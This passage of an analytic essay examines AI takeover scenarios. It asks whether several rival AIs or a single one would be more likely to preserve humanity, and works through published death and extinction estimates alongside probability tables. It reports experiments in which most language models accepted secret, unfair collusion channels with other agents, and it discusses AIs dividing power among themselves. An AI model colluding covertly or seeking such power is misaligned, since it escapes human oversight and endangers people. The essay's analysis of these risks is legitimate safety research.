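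Others hope that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it might want a firm rule against robbing the weak, much as workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. But the AIs could write a rule that protects only AIs, and a group that had just seized power from humans would already have treated humans as an exception.

Experiments suggest that many current models will join a secret alliance if offered one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had models play two four-player games, one about bluffing and one about sharing resources. They offered the models a private channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and told them this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time.

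The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, these two accepted between 49 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the tool. GPT-4.1 nearly always picked Claude to share the hints with, and because Claude refused, only 3 percent of those alliances went ahead.

*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative task a private channel without telling them to collude. With about 58 percent of the models, the pair gained some advantage compared with a version where everyone talked in public. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure counts any advantage above zero, which chance alone could produce about half the time. Prompting the agents to collude raised the figure to 79 percent.

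In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also reported on cooperation among OpenAI agents that their developer hadn't intended.

All of this is weak evidence about AIs strong enough to take over. The models in the two collusion experiments were playing for points, and their rivals were other AIs. Agreeing to share hints in a card game is very different from trusting a rival with half the universe. The results are mainly a reason not to assume that AIs from different developers would refuse to work together.

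### The caring AI at the table

Humans would be bad at negotiating with AIs, for the reasons given in the alliance argument, but an AI that cares about people can negotiate on their behalf. It can talk as quickly as the other AIs, check their code as well as they can check its own, and ask for Earth as part of its share. The alliance argument therefore doesn't show that an agreement among AIs would ignore human survival.

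The better AIs are at making agreements, the easier it is for one that cares about humans to save them. AIs that can reliably divide galaxies among themselves can also reliably trade a few galaxies for people's lives. The ability to form alliances therefore makes humans more likely to lose power, but less likely to go extinct if at least one AI in the alliance cares about them.

The caring AI would have to be strong enough for the others to include it in an agreement. If the others have no reason to share the universe with humans, they have no reason to share it with a weak AI either, and the strongest few could agree to divide everything without it. The caring AI would also have to make sure the others kept their promise. At the Berlin Conference, the powers pledged to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes", but King Leopold of Belgium then ran the Congo so brutally that millions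 of people may have died.

Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one cares about preserving humans, but it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose each AI has an independent 20 percent chance of caring, any two have a 1 percent chance of failing to trust each other, and a single failure is enough to restart the race. Five AIs form 10 pairs, and the chance that at least one AI cares and every pair trusts each other is 61 percent. Twenty AIs form 190 pairs, and the chance falls to 15 percent, lower than the 20 percent for a single AI with no rivals. If the twenty only had to trust one jointly built successor, and each had a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance would be 81 percent.

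## How published death and extinction estimates treat the number of AIs

Having more AIs makes it more likely that at least one cares about people, but it also brings races, wars and failed agreements that a single ruling AI wouldn't face. Several writers have guessed how many people would die after an AI takeover, but none gives separate figures for one AI and for several. We therefore have to infer the effect of the number of AIs from the reasoning behind their estimates.

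### Estimates that mix death with disempowerment

The most familiar estimates don't help much because they don't separate human deaths from the loss of power to AIs. People who work on AI often quote a "p(doom)", which Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), describes as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Many people use "existential catastrophe" both for a future in which everyone dies and for one in which AIs hold all the power and everyone lives. Two people who both say 30 percent may therefore disagree completely about whether anyone would die. Fifty-nine people due to attend a February 2026 summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but the question didn't separate the two.

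*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, separated mass loss of life from disempowerment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.) Twelve people estimated the chance of mass loss of life if AGI arrives, and their median was 15 percent. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15 percent, from five to seven people. About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered a question about definitions didn't count disempowerment as doom.

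The poll doesn't show that half of all takeovers would involve mass death. Its first figure can include catastrophes in which AIs kill many people without taking control, and the medians come from two different groups, so they can't be meaningfully combined. A dozen volunteers from one forum are also a weak sample.

The poll asked people to consider whether humans would suffer collateral damage in a war between AIs, but it didn't ask how many AIs they were imagining. One respondent who gave 15 percent was worried about such wars and about how quickly developers replace their models. A model that expects to be shut down soon has a reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. On this view, a single company's successive models could create some of the same pressure that rivals create, even if only one runs at a time.

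### Greenblatt's estimate step by step

Redwood Research's essay gives the most detailed estimate. Greenblatt starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He guesses that there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motivation isn't enough. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is then

$$0.85\times(1-0.20)=0.68,$$

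which he rounds to 70 percent.

He then lowers the 20 percent to 15, because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for humans, and a motivation that strong would probably overcome most obstacles. This raises the result to 72 percent. He raises it again, to about 75 percent, because the AIs might not want to industrialize quickly. That leaves a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

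Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a further 8 percent chance of many deaths, and a 4 percent chance of extinction, from AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. If industry hasn't killed everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

He doesn't show how he combines these numbers, but we can come close by treating the three causes as independent. The chance of extinction is then

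$$1-0.85\times0.96\times0.95\approx 22\%,$$

compared with his figure of about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people die. Expected deaths are therefore

$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx 51\%$$

of everyone alive, which he gives as around 50 percent. He calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes", so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The structure is more useful, because it shows which guesses matter.

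### Where the number of AIs enters

The 20 percent covers three ways a slight motivation to preserve humans could fail. The AIs might be impatient, they might be in a race and unable to coordinate, or they might never get around to acting on such a small goal. Greenblatt doesn't say how much each contributes. If the three were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 7 percent chance, and removing the race would raise the 68 percent to only about 73.

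However, that 7 percent would be an average over all takeovers, including those by a single AI, where no race is possible. If half of all takeovers left several AIs in power, the chance of a fatal race in those cases would be about 14 percent. This seems low unless the AIs usually reach an agreement in time, since even building shelters could take more resources than an AI with only a slight motivation to preserve humans would give up.

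The number of AIs also affects whether fast industrialization happens at all. In Greenblatt's arithmetic, people survive roughly three percent of takeovers only because the AIs don't want to industrialize fast, which implies about a 10 percent chance that AIs are content with slow growth. If each of five AIs independently had that chance, all five would be content only one time in 100,000. So those three percentage points practically disappear when several AIs share power, unless the AIs have similar attitudes to growth or those content with slow growth can restrain the others.

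His estimate of deaths during the takeover also depends on the number of AIs, because he thinks that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass killing. He doesn't say how many AIs his figures assume. If having many rival AIs doubled both figures, takeover attempts would kill half of humanity on average and have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The total chance of extinction would only rise from 22 to about 27 percent, but expected deaths would rise from about half of humanity to two thirds.

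Greenblatt's calculation has no separate step for the possible benefit of having several AIs. His 85 percent is a single guess about whatever AIs end up in power, and it does not rise with the number of AIs. He may have had several in mind when he chose it, but anyone using his estimate to compare one AI with five would have to add an adjustment for the number.

### How sensitive the estimate is

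The commenter who compared slight caring to a taste for apples thinks Greenblatt has the 20 percent backwards, because small motivations fail by default and matter only if an AI has some extra feature, such as strongly diminishing returns. The argument's chapters on races and failed agreements also give reasons to raise the figure.

If the chance that slight motivation isn't enough were 50 percent instead of 20, the first product would fall from 68 to about 43 percent. The table extends this calculation to extinction. It leaves out Greenblatt's two adjustments, keeps his other causes of death, and assumes that 60 percent of industrial disasters kill everyone, as his figures of 15 and 25 percent imply.

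| Chance that slight motivation isn't enough | Chance that it exists and is enough | Extinction from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 22% |
| 20% | 68% | 26% |
| 50% | 43% | 40% |
| 80% | 17% | 54% |

These figures illustrate how the estimate varies, and the 60 percent is especially doubtful. If a race kept Earth heating until no shelter could survive, nearly every industrial disaster would end in extinction.

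Strong motivation would reduce the effect of a race, but perhaps not by much. Greenblatt counts an AI as strongly motivated if it would give up a thousandth of its resources. In the earlier example of two AIs doubling their industry every month, one of them had to give up 17 times that much to build shelters, so an AI could be strongly motivated in his sense and still not save anyone.

The estimate depends even more on whether the AIs are motivated to preserve humans at all. One reader of Redwood Research's essay puts the chance of that at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with that range, while keeping his 20 percent chance that slight motivation fails, lowers the first product to between 8 and 12 percent. Assumptions about races could lower it that far only if slight motivation failed at least 85 percent of the time.

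Soares is skeptical that an outcome as specific as an AI keeping humans alive to sell them to aliens deserves a high probability. Greenblatt has put the chance that AIs are kind enough on their own at roughly 50 percent. So if we ignored trade, the first product would be 40 percent, and it would be much lower if we also agreed with Soares that most slight kindness wouldn't preserve actual humans.

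In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares doesn't give a probability. He says he isn't arguing with high confidence that humans won't get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. But he says every plausible continuation of humanity he can see passes through something he would call death. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about what counts as death.

The post refers throughout to "the AI", and two commenters disagreed, without giving probabilities, about whether the number of AIs matters. One objected that the wording seems to assume a single AI in charge of the world. This commenter would agree with Soares in that case, but thinks it's unlikely. The other replied that the number makes no difference, because several AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humans out.

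### Christiano's estimate and Greenblatt's earlier ones

The number of AIs matters more for Christiano, who sees conflict among them as the main danger after a takeover. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that if AIs take over, the chance of billions of deaths is more like 50 percent than 99. Elsewhere in 2023 he gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one, which also implies about a 50 percent chance of mass death if AIs take over. He warned readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure.

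We can't infer from his overall figure of 50 percent how much worse he thinks several AIs would be. If half of takeovers left one AI in power, the chance of billions of deaths could be 30 percent with one AI and 70 percent with several, or 45 and 55 percent. His emphasis on conflict suggests he would give the higher number to several AIs, but he has also said that survival depends mainly on AIs caring a little about humans, and having several AIs may make it more likely that at least one does.

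In an earlier comment in the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated a 50 percent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would kill everyone if they did, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later edited the comment to say that both outcomes seemed notably less likely. His revised figures were perhaps 40 percent for killing more than half of humanity and 20 percent for killing more than 99 percent.

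His 25 percent estimate for extinction in Redwood Research's essay is higher than his revised 20 percent estimate for AIs killing more than 99 percent of people, even though the second outcome includes the first. The difference probably doesn't mean much, since he described the earlier numbers as extremely rough and gave "1/3 ish" on another day. When someone asked why his first estimate was so high, he mentioned conflict between AIs and humans, but not conflict among AIs. So two people can both estimate about 50 percent and still disagree about whether more AIs would make things worse.

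### Whether a takeover would kill half of humanity

Greenblatt's average of 50 percent includes many cases in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survive. Levin, who criticized his estimates on LessWrong, thinks such cases are unlikely. Overall, Levin gives advanced AI a 63 percent chance of killing fewer than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance of killing everyone or leaving only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. If AIs take over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

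Levin argues that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Societies also tend to limit damage until their defenses fail, and then the damage grows very quickly. For example, a pandemic kills far more people once hospitals are full and drug factories have shut down. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and few kill around half of the people aboard.

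If every takeover killed either almost nobody or everybody, an expected death toll of 50 percent of people would mean a 50 percent chance of extinction, twice Greenblatt's estimate of that chance.

Levin mostly considers a single confrontation between humans and an AI. Rivalry among AIs could produce more cases in which some people die and others survive, because several failed attacks can each kill part of the population, and an AI busy fighting its rivals may have no time to kill the survivors. But if an attack destroyed power grids and hospitals, Levin would presumably expect the next one to be far deadlier.

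The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more hopeful estimate in the discussion under *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson 2026). He said that if AIs disempower humanity, the chance that the human species continues past 2100 is over 50 percent, and maybe 80 percent or more. His reasoning comes closest to the many-AIs argument, because he thinks it would be enough if "a tiny fraction of AIs care a tiny amount", since sustaining people would take only a tiny part of the AIs' resources. Besides kindness and trade, he suggests that AIs might keep people alive out of nostalgia, to run scientific experiments, or to honor promises they made to win some humans over.

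If only a few AIs care about humans, and only slightly, they could offer little to preserve them. Suppose these AIs held a thousandth of all resources and each gave up a millionth of its share. The total, a billionth of all resources, would be barely enough to keep Earth livable, and only if the other AIs accepted the trade and weren't racing.

MacAskill's 80 percent and Greenblatt's 75 percent chance of avoiding extinction are estimates of slightly different things. MacAskill's figure covers disempowerment in general, and he thinks most people would feel fairly comfortable with it in most such scenarios. Greenblatt's covers only takeovers by badly misaligned AIs. In either case, billions of people could die without humanity going extinct.

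Linch, another participant in Hutchinson's discussion, mostly agreed with MacAskill but, like Levin, expects the death toll to fall at one extreme or the other. Linch thinks even a very violent takeover is more likely to kill under 5 percent or over 95 percent of people than around 35 percent.

### When five AIs are safer than one

We can put the benefit and the danger of numbers into one comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that a single AI cares about people and $A_n$ the chance that at least one of $n$ AIs does. Suppose a single caring AI always saves people. With $n$ AIs, let $k$ be the fraction of cases with a caring AI in which people also survive the added dangers of rivalry. Several AIs are then safer than one if $kA_n>p$, or

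$$k>\frac{p}{A_n}.$$

For five independent AIs that each have a 20 percent chance of caring, $A_5$ is 67 percent. Five AIs are therefore safer than one if people survive the added dangers at least 30 percent of the time. The table gives this break-even point for other cases. "Partly shared" refers to the earlier example, where training has a 50 percent chance of leaving no AI caring.

| Chance that one AI cares | Values | 2 AIs | 5 AIs | 20 AIs |
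|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | independent | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 20% | independent | 56% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% | partly shared | 63% | 43% | 40% |
| 85% | independent | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| any | all alike | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows $p$ or $k$, but they show when several AIs are better for people than one. If each AI is unlikely to care and the AIs' values are independent, people can be better off with several AIs even if rivalry between them is very dangerous. If a single AI would probably care, even a modest added danger from rivalry outweighs the benefit of having more. If all the AIs have the same values, having more of them can only make people worse off.

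We can apply this to Greenblatt's numbers. Suppose slight motivation fails 20 percent of the time with one AI and 50 percent of the time with five, because of races. Then about 63 percent ($0.5/0.8$) of the cases that would have gone well without rivalry still do. Under these assumptions, five AIs are safer than one if $p$ is 20 percent, but not if it's 85 percent.

With $p$ at 20 percent, the chance that some AI cares and its motivation is enough rises from 16 percent with one AI to 34 percent with five independent ones, or 23 percent if their values are partly shared. With $p$ at 85 percent, going from one AI to five independent ones lowers the chance from 68 to 50 percent. Under these assumptions, someone who shares Greenblatt's optimism about motivation should prefer a single AI, while the reader who gave 10 to 15 percent should prefer five, unless the AIs are very alike. With $p$ at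 1 percent, five AIs raise the chance only from 0.8 to 2.5 percent.

The fraction $k$ also depends on how many AIs there are. In two earlier examples, each AI had a 5 percent chance of being hostile, and each pair had a 1 percent chance of failing to trust each other. If either problem is fatal, people survive both about 72 percent of the time when five AIs include one that cares, well above the break-even point of 30 percent. With twenty AIs, people survive both only about 5 percent of the time, far below the break-even point of 20 percent, even though at least one of the twenty almost certainly cares.

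The test for whether more AIs improve a person's own chance of survival is stricter than the test for humanity's. Suppose rivalry among five AIs kills half of all people even when it doesn't cause extinction. If $p$ is 20 percent, five AIs give each person a better chance than one AI only if humanity avoids extinction in more than 59 percent of the cases where at least one AI cares about humans. The threshold for improving humanity's chance of survival is 30 percent. If the AIs' values are partly shared, the threshold for individual survival rises to 87 percent.
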